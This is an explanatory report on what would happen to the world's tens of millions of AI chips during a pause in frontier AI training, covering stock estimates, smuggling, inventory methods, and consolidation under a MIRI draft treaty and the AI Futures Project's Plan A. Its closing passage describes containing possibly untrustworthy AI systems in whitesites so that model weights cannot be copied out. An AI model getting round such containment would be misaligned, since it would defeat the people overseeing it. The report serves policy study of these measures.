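# Consolidating, monitoring and retiring existing AI chips during a pause in AI development

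## What a pause leaves in place: the existing stock of AI chips

A pause in AI development is a period in which governments forbid anyone to train AI models more capable than those that already exist. People who propose one mostly worry that AI systems will become too capable to control before researchers know how to make them safe. A ban on training would leave existing AI chips in place. In late 2026, there are tens of millions of H100-class processors, most of them less than two years old, and the largest data centers that house them can draw as much electricity as a city. Whoever controls these chips could resume training on the day the pause ended, or earlier by violating it.

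Anyone designing a pause must decide what happens to the existing chips. Governments could count them, move them into buildings with inspectors, limit what they can be used for, or buy and destroy them. All of these options would take money and political effort, and it isn't clear that any of them would prevent a sudden jump in capability once training resumed. Much depends on how many chips there are and who has them.

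### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, graphics processors (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called TPUs. A model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and the most capable ("frontier") models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets the parameters. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, calculate how each parameter should change to make the output slightly better, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, and the parameters stay fixed. The same chips can do both training and inference, which causes most of the difficulties with a pause.

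Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The common yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (sixteen binary digits for each number). A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Nearly all the figures below are estimates from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, whose *AI Chip Sales* compares chips at 8-bit precision instead. The choice rarely matters, because halving the number of digits usually doubles a chip's speed.

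Frontier training runs need many chips to finish within months. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Chips in a large run spend a lot of time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their rated speed, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need just under five months.

Chips used for training also have to exchange data quickly. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, fill the memory of 25 H100s, so engineers split the model across chips. They then train many copies of it in parallel on different examples. After each step, the chips combine the updates from every copy so that all copies keep the same parameters, and one slow link delays the rest. Inference requires less communication. A large model still occupies several chips, but different users' conversations can be processed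 independently, so a company can serve them from small, separate groups of machines.

A secret frontier project would therefore need thousands of expensive, specialized chips working together, which would be hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole approach to verification on this point. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction.

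### How many there are

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, assuming three months between sale and operation. No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI builds its totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

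That number is already well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the 2025 figures keep growing at this rate, about 50 million H100-equivalents will have been sold by the end of 2026, and about 40 million will be running.

Extrapolating from data center power gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. The largest get slightly more than one H100-equivalent from each kilowatt, and at that rate all 96 would hold around 16 million. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing. Together, these figures imply a world total of about 37 million H100-equivalents running in the autumn, perhaps fewer because smaller sites may well have older and less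 efficient chips. A range of 30 to 50 million seems defensible.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the computing power the whole industry had sold up to the end of 2025.

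Such fast growth also means that most of the stock is new. If sales rise 2.5-fold every year, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, and 84% is less than two. Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out chips from its totals, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and the early generations were much smaller. A government that waited for the stock to wear out would be starting with mostly new chips.

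### Who owns them, and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, most of it in TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls.

This is fairly good news for a pause, since a handful of American companies could account for most of the stock. But the remaining 29 percent of the 20 million is still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough in raw numbers for more than fifty simultaneous runs on the scale of the 100,000-chip example above.

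AI chips are often used by companies that don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the total running. Google DeepMind had slightly under half of Google's share. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements and social media posts, power search engine features, or serve other cloud customers. A ban aimed only at the well-known AI laboratories would not affect most of the world's AI chips, and nearly all of those could in principle be used for training.

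A breakdown by country is harder to find. Epoch AI's ownership figures group chips by company rather than location, and American firms often build abroad. Epoch AI's map of large sites shows the United States well ahead, with 14 in Texas alone, while the fifth-largest site by power is in Malaysia. The table lists the four largest sites by computing capacity and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, whose figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

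| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

These are estimates from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the power figure should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's figures also vary between its own pages, and its *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The growth is clear enough, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's leading system in March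 2025, the first Colossus, had 200,000 chips and had cost $7 billion in hardware. Its successor is more than five times as large.

Epoch AI's list of data centers is the best public one, but it covers the sites that are easy to find. If those sites hold 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, more than half is elsewhere. Some of it will be in data centers below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says are harder to find.

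### Compute overhang

The standard worry about this hardware is called compute overhang, in which computing capacity and methods build up unused during a pause and could then produce a rapid jump in capability. The chips may stand idle during a pause or do other work until their owners redirect them to training. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding methods that get more capability out of each FLOP, and they can go on doing so with small experiments that a limit on large training runs would not catch. Effective compute is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the gain from better methods.

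Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 40,000 for training and 60,000 to serve customers. Its latest model took 100 days to train on the 40,000. Governments then ban frontier training for three years. The company complies, buys no new chips, and switches its training chips to serving customers. Meanwhile, researchers around the world keep publishing methods that double capability per FLOP each year (a round number for illustration).

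When the ban lifts, the company uses all 100,000 chips for a 100-day training run, with 2.5 times the physical compute of its last run. Three years of better methods make that compute eight times as effective. The new run therefore has 20 times the effective compute of the old one, even though nobody broke the pause and the company added no chips. If the company had kept buying chips and its fleet had grown 2.5-fold each year, the new run would have had more than 300 times the effective compute of the old one.

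Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With the example's yearly doubling from better methods, ordinary progress is tenfold a year, so a factor of 20 corresponds to about 16 months of progress. Three years without the pause would have brought a factor of 1,000, so the pause has still slowed progress a great deal. One drawback is that the 16 months of progress arrive in a single 100-day run, with no intermediate models for anyone to test or get used to.

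If inspectors in this example kept the company to its original 40,000 chips, the factor of 2.5 would disappear and the jump would shrink from 20-fold to 8-fold. Shrinking it further would require governments to slow the research or remove a large part of the chips. Scher and colleagues expect models trained right at their treaty's limit to become more capable over time, potentially much more, which is why they want restrictions on research.

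### Two designs for a pause

Two proposals describe in detail what would happen to the chips during a pause. The draft that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, and has since revised, would stop large training runs now. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, and Grok 4 about 500 times. All but small groups of chips would have to move into monitored facilities, where they could keep running existing models. The halt could last for decades.

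*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, places its pause in the mid-2030s, much later than the MIRI draft does. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, and takes the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For most of the story, computing capacity keeps growing under monitoring while governments try to slow the search for better algorithms. By the time of the pause, the chip stock would be far larger than today's, but inspectors would have had years to learn where it is. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to start with tens of millions of chips that nobody has ever had to declare to an international inspector.

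No government is known to have adopted either design. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI, which doesn't expect states to adopt the full treaty at once, outlines a gradual route in its *Summary* of May 2026. In the opening stage, the United States and China each begin to track the AI hardware within their own borders.

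## Finding and counting the chips that already exist

Tracking the AI hardware inside its own borders, the first step on MIRI's gradual route, is mostly an administrative task for a government. It can order companies to report their chips, inspect their accounts and send the police to anyone who refuses. A rival government can do none of this. Washington would want to know whether Beijing had found all the chips in China and whether it was hiding some of them itself, and Beijing would have the same doubts about Washington. Scher and colleagues treat the two problems separately in their draft treaty, and several of the methods they list help a great deal with one but very little with the other.

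### Following chips from the factory

An inventory starts with declarations. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must report it to their own government, and international inspectors would probably need the figures too. Officials then check the declarations against several years of sales records from the few companies that sell AI chips in large numbers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from firms such as Dell and Supermicro that build them into servers. If Nvidia's records list 5,000 chips for a customer that has declared 3,000, the customer has to explain where the other 2,000 are.

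Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer counting chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow, so counting can start at a few places, whereas a covert data center may be hard to detect. Detection would be harder still if better methods for training over slow links let developers split the work of one large data center among many smaller buildings.

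Sales records can also help a foreign inspector. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs got their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for Nvidia chips in China but less convincing for Huawei's, because those records belong to a Chinese company that answers to its government. Inspectors would want some independent check on Huawei's output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes visits to chip factories, though a visit probably reveals more about current production than about chips made three years ago. It also suggests using customs data, which might show a country importing far more chips than its declared data centers need, and bank reports of unusually large hardware purchases.

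### Looking for the buildings

AI chips use a lot of electricity when running and turn nearly all of it into heat. The largest sites run roughly one H100-equivalent per kilowatt. At that rate, 100,000 of them draw about 100 megawatts and 10,000 draw about 10. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding sites of either size, which have electrical substations, large footprints and a distinctive heat signature. Big transmission lines are also visible from orbit, and burying one takes a long time and requires visible construction work. Under the draft, inspectors would also visit aluminum smelters, which draw comparable power, to make sure nobody has converted them into data centers.

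The 10-megawatt end of this range may be optimistic, since Epoch AI already has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, but few outsiders can know how well they would pick out a 10-megawatt site among the world's factories and warehouses. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could disguise a data center as another power-hungry facility or divide its chips among smaller sites.

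Images also miss chips that aren't running. About 4 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. These chips draw no power, so inspectors can find them only through paperwork or someone who knows where they are.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

A large data center involves many people, including the researchers who use it, the technicians who maintain the cooling and the vendors who sold the servers. The host government can interview many of them. Foreign inspectors would get fewer interviews and would use them mainly to spot-check the host government's reports.

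Whistleblowers matter more to the foreign rival, which may have no other source inside a military site. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. It awarded $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement. Scher and colleagues note that paying whistleblowers in another country might look like bribing its citizens to defect. They cite American precedents for offering such people safety, including a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists and other technical experts.

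They also expect that governments would sign such a treaty only amid widespread alarm about AI, so some people inside a secret project would share that alarm. This seems a reasonable guess, but a government that planned to cheat would pick its staff for loyalty, and Wasil and colleagues warn that it might physically or digitally prevent those staff from contacting anyone.

Most of these sources yield only a suspicion, which someone then has to check on site. The draft therefore includes challenge inspections, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member can request an inspection of any site on another member's territory. Inspectors can easily recognize a large data center from the inside, but they may not get there before the chips are moved. The draft's dispute procedure allows a suspected government five days to explain itself. If inspectors had to wait for the explanation,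 they could miss a small cluster, since a few hundred chips would fit in a truck.

### How detection gets harder as clusters shrink

Scher and colleagues rate each method for clusters of different sizes, with separate ratings for a government searching its own country and for international verification. In the table, "strong" means they call a method very useful, and "weak" means they call it somewhat useful but unreliable. "All sizes" means clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or more.

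| Method | Government at home | Suspicious rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong at all sizes | Strong at all sizes |
| Sales records | Strong down to 1,000, then weak | Strong at all sizes |
| Inspections | Strong down to 100, then weak | Strong down to 100, then weak |
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong down to 10,000, weak at 1,000 | Strong down to 10,000, weak at 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | Weak, and only from 10,000 up | Strong, but only from 10,000 up |
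| Interviews and human intelligence | Strong down to 100, then weak | Weak at all sizes |
| Whistleblowers | Weak at all sizes | Strong at all sizes |
| Black-market monitoring | Weak at 1,000, strong at 100 and below | Strong at 10,000 and below |
| Sting operations | Strong at 100 and below | No use |

The ratings for clusters of 100,000 and 10,000 chips are nearly the same, and under the draft governments would be monitoring both on the first day. The draft allows ten days for clusters above 1,000 chips. At that size power monitoring no longer helps and images become unreliable, so investigators depend on sales records and on people who built or maintain the sites. For clusters above 100 chips, the limit is a hundred days. A hundred chips use less electricity than a large supermarket, and a government searching its own territory would look for them partly by offering to buy them and by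 posing as a black-market dealer. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, even inspections and interviews become unreliable, and the search would take two years. The draft includes no plan to register single chips.

A foreign rival has fewer ways to find small collections of chips. It can read the declarations and sales records, monitor smugglers and hope for a whistleblower. The strong rating for mandatory reports seems generous in this case, since the rival suspects the government that collects them. Perhaps the reports are useful mainly because they commit that government to a list, so that any unlisted site is evidence of a violation.

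The deadlines would be very hard to meet without earlier preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will already be tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents when the treaty takes effect, and that large sites will hold most of the chips. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that owners could readily declare. That may be right, but Epoch AI's public list covers less than half of this computing, so governments would have to find many of those large sites in company records.

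### The accounts

Once the declarations are in, inspectors can estimate what is missing by subtraction:

undeclared stock = chips produced − verified losses − declared chips

All three terms on the right contain errors. The production figure depends on manufacturers' records, which may be incomplete or, for a state-backed manufacturer, false. Losses are chips that have failed or been scrapped, and an owner could report a working chip as broken and keep it. The MIRI draft suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them later. The declared total depends on inspectors counting correctly and on nobody moving chips to another site between visits.

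Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents have been produced. Inspectors verify that 300,000 are gone and count 19.4 million in declared facilities. That leaves another 300,000 unaccounted for, which is 1.5% of the total but more chips than the first Colossus held.

Suppose the production figure could be wrong by 1% (200,000 chips), and the other two by 100,000 each. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 245,000. The undeclared stock could then be between about 55,000 and 545,000. If the errors all skew the estimate in the same direction, as they might when someone is cheating, they add up to 400,000, and the estimate can't establish that any chips are missing. To get the uncertainty down to 50,000, inspectors would need to know production to within a quarter of a percent, even if the other two figures were exact. Epoch AI's public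 estimates are far less precise than that.

Totals alone are therefore not enough. Inspectors would do better to match serial numbers, so that they can mark each chip as seen, destroyed or missing. A list of missing chips also includes the last known buyer of each, which gives investigators somewhere to start. The number of chips to track keeps growing as companies sell more. If they have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, 1.5% of that is 750,000.

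### Chips that have already gone missing

This subtraction has already revealed a large gap for one company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the missing 50,000 in its evidence on smuggling to China, though it allows that possibly none of them went there. In the other large case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Together with smaller cases, the allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

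Most chip smuggling probably goes undetected, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method discounts the known cases for doubtful allegations, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the volume. It gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles and gives 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the weakest part because it is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected about as often.

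On a much smaller scale, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Searching public contracts can find quantities this small, but only where buyers publish their contracts.

The median estimate of 660,000 chips is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and roughly a third of China's. Some of these chips would be declared in a pause. Selling them is legal inside China, so Beijing could order the owners to report them, and it might agree to do so if Washington promised not to punish anyone. Recent guidance from the US Commerce Department is a partial precedent. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), it lets firms that bought controlled hardware without a license keep running it until further notice. FDD regards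 this as a gap in enforcement, but it could help an inventory, because owners who expect to lose their chips have a good reason to hide them.

The same guidance concerned chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. FDD says it is unclear how many chips reached Chinese firms this way. An inventory would have to record who controls each chip as well as where it is, or the chips in a Malaysian data center could be counted under the wrong country.

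### Plan A's estimate of what would stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast how many chips a determined government could hide. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to Plan A, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the group thinks the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A doesn't depend on finding the rest. Alexander says the group expects that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive.

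In its underlying model, the group assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States act competently. With 80% confidence, the group puts the amount China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence at between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. So 98.5% coverage roughly corresponds to the pessimistic end of that range.

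*Introducing Plan A* treats the missing 1.5% as a share of China's chips, but the model's range refers to the world's. At the end of 2025 China had around 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled ones. Hiding 1.5% of those would mean hiding 30,000 chips, while 1.5% of the world's 20 million would be 300,000, or about 15% of China's total. An American negotiator might accept a deal if the smaller number could be hidden but reject it if the larger number could.

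In Plan A's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000. Plan A's median estimate for such a project is higher, about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance of detection. Plan A puts the chance that a covert project would secretly produce AI better than top human experts before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by then at about 50%.

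The authors hold these numbers tentatively. Many of them had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial and have asked for more research on preventing and detecting such projects. The smuggling figures are another reason for caution. If 3% of the world's stock has already slipped past American export controls, a search would have to recover at least half of those chips, and prevent any further diversion, to get the missing share down to 1.5%. Beijing could make that easy by declaring them, but without its help the 98.5% figure looks ambitious.

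### Location checks in law and in practice

Inspectors would have an easier job if chips could prove where they were. The usual proposal is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it nearer the server. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the key the main security problem.

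Existing chips would need a software update before their location could be tracked. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline the update, and that current chips' security probably wouldn't withstand a determined government. They would bundle location tracking with security patches to encourage owners to install the update, and they expect tracking to work mainly against private owners.

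In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow tracking by facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

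The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November lawmakers were still considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds the committee's text weak, though she says she has no legal experience. The Commerce Department could choose just one of about four mechanisms and would have up to a year to impose it. If it chose inspections, they would only have to be "periodic", and an owner who can predict a visit can move chips out beforehand. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice.

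Even a strict version would cover only part of what a pause needs. As worded, the requirement applies to chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. It would leave out chips inside the United States and those already in a foreign data center that never change hands. China also sees the bill as hostile. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported on China's reaction in July, when American lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the defense bill.

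Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. But C4ADS warns that American export controls still have no permanent legal framework. Customer checks also don't create a register of existing chips. For a mutual inventory, both governments would have to require their own companies to report the chips they already own.

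### Does counting chips mean watching everyone's computer?

Some critics of Plan A say that tracking chips would require an Orwellian surveillance state. Alexander replies that the rules would fall on chip factories, their large customers and data centers, and that ordinary people would hardly notice. He compares them to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a household laptop doesn't contain anything like it. No government could secretly link enough ordinary devices to train a frontier model. Linking them is very inefficient, and Plan A estimates that training one model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

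This answers the objection for most people, but it works better for Plan A than for the MIRI draft. The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, is far more than a household owns. But to find clusters that small, governments would have to question people at startups and universities, monitor repair shops and run sting operations. The firmware rule would affect even people with a single AI chip, because it would impose location tracking on any chip whose owner wants security patches. Gaming cards do similar arithmetic more slowly, so who the rules affected would depend heavily on how the treaty defined an AI chip.

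The exemption for consumer hardware might also not last. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A might call for capping it with tradable permits or having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and a halt under the MIRI draft could last for decades.

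## Gathering chips into declared facilities

A list of chips goes out of date as soon as somebody moves one. The MIRI draft therefore follows the search with consolidation, in which governments move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a limited number of declared facilities that inspectors can keep visiting. Plan A includes a similar step. Both plans rely heavily on fences, cameras and guards because the security built into current chips is probably too weak.

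### The rules in Article V

Article V of the draft gives each government 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, it must send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the links between them, and serial numbers where these exist. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

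An owner with two eight-chip H100 servers in a building has exactly 16 chips and can keep them there. Adding a third server would make the set a covered cluster. Moving that server to another site wouldn't avoid this, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to get under the limit. It also forbids rotating small groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would monitor sales of anything larger than one H100-equivalent, in case somebody assembles a new cluster from loose chips.

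Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a government can move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. These rules make the inspectors' job simpler because an unreported truckload of AI chips is itself a violation, and they don't need to prove what the chips were for.

The inspectorate can also demand further consolidation if a country keeps its chips in too many places to monitor. The draft sets no maximum number of sites, but it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. It also discourages governments from keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because this could make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues don't make this a requirement, because many data centers mix the two and separating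 them might cause more trouble than it saves.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit follows from the draft's ceilings on training. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98×10¹⁵ operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run gets half of this, which they consider optimistic but realistic. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 0.5 × 1.98×10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58×10¹⁶ operations per second.

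The table shows how long 16 chips would take to reach various sizes of training run, with 64 chips for comparison.

| Size of run | Status under the draft | 16 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Needs approval above this size | 7.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ceiling for further training of older models | 73 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling for new models | 2 years | 6 months |
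| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited (the size of Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 250 years |

The draft bases its case for a 16-chip limit on how long training would take. People with small undeclared clusters could reach the training threshold that requires approval in 7.3 days without asking for it, but training a prohibited new model would take them two years, which is impractically long. The limit protects much less against further training of existing models, because an undeclared cluster could pass the ceiling for that training in under eleven weeks.

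One critic argued online that the limit is needlessly low. He calculated, using 16-bit speeds, that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs, and he pointed out that those runs haven't caused a catastrophe. He proposed a limit at which a small cluster would still need about 50 years to train a frontier model, even if training methods became ten times more efficient. That works out to about 64 chips.

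The reply to the critic pointed out that the draft prohibits all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while he wanted to prevent runs of 5×10²⁶. It also recommended using 8-bit speeds, which halve all of his time estimates. Under the draft's ceiling, 64 chips would be enough for a prohibited run in six months.

The critic's allowance for better methods also looks too small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years. If the draft's limits on research did not slow this trend, even a limit of 16 chips could become too high, and the inspectorate might have to lower it to 8.

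So the disagreement is mostly about the 10²⁴ ceiling. Anyone who accepts that ceiling should probably accept a chip limit close to 16. Someone who thinks considerably larger models are safe could reasonably set the limit at 64, and governments could then avoid some of the hardest searching.

### What happens to the buildings and the chips

Large data centers would stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. Inspectors would count the chips and then set up cameras to catch anyone adding, removing or modifying hardware. According to Scher and Thiergart, this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. The inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

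Monitoring the entrances and exits of a data center matters as much as monitoring its server halls. Under the START treaty on nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors monitored the exits of certain missile factories. Scher and Thiergart propose the same for data centers, with both sides watching everything that goes in or out. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them, and that the system could be ready in less than two years.

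*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two further practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One is using cameras that reveal any tampering when inspectors check them on site. The other is comparing the building with its design documents to make sure it has no hidden room where an owner could keep undeclared chips.

Inspectors could also put seals on server cabinets or lock the equipment in tamper-evident enclosures. A seal shows that somebody has opened a cabinet, though it can't stop them from doing so. Seals would work best on chips that are switched off. In a working data center, technicians have to open cabinets to replace failed parts, so an inspector would need to watch each repair or reseal the cabinet afterward.

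A government might also learn to fake a seal. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on retrofitting existing data centers, therefore treats seals as only one layer of protection. Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would check the seals and sensors at random. The stated goal is to keep the cost of the retrofit below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. The first Colossus had $7 billion of hardware, so its retrofit would need to cost less than $700 million, and ideally less than $70 million.

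Small clusters may have to move into larger data centers, where their owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this much of a burden, because cloud customers already work this way. That seems right for a startup, but a hospital or a bank might object more strongly if it bought its own chips to keep its data on site.

The chips also need somewhere to go. If 99% of AI computing is already in large data centers, as Rodriguez and Cox estimate for Plan A, the other 1% would be about 400,000 of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running. These would need at least 400 megawatts, about half the power available for computing at Stargate Abilene. If the share outside large sites were 10%, they would need about 4 gigawatts, more than four times the supply of Colossus 2. Some medium-sized sites could become declared facilities, so fewer chips would have to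 move. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build more capacity, but they probably couldn't build much in 120 days. Inspectors could store the surplus chips switched off in the meantime, though owners would resent losing the use of them.

### One deadline or several

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have 10 days to come under monitoring, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. Intelligence agencies could improve their search methods while inspectors dealt with the largest sites. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a loose precedent. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

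However, a staged schedule gives governments more opportunities to hide chips. Nobody can quietly move a 100,000-chip data center in ten days, but the small clusters that are easiest to hide would get the most warning. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring notice of all transfers from the first day, even at sites that inspectors wouldn't reach for months.

Governments may have to gather chips in stages, since they could hardly gather the smallest clusters within 120 days if finding them takes two years. A single deadline would still be useful as a legal cutoff, after which any undeclared cluster would be a violation.

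### Plan A's whitesites

Plan A calls its declared facilities whitesites. They are licensed data centers that the rival government's auditors can inspect, and they would hold all new chips as well as the existing ones. The main difference from the MIRI draft is that companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training new models in whitesites for years, up to a capability ceiling that the American and Chinese governments raise together. Under the MIRI draft, declared facilities would mostly run old models.

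Auditors would need to know a good deal about the work at each site. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Any site that trained models would also have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs.

Whitesites would also have to contain the AI systems inside them. Plan A expects models as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and it doesn't assume that they will be trustworthy. A whitesite's connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades. Guards would search people entering and leaving for storage devices.

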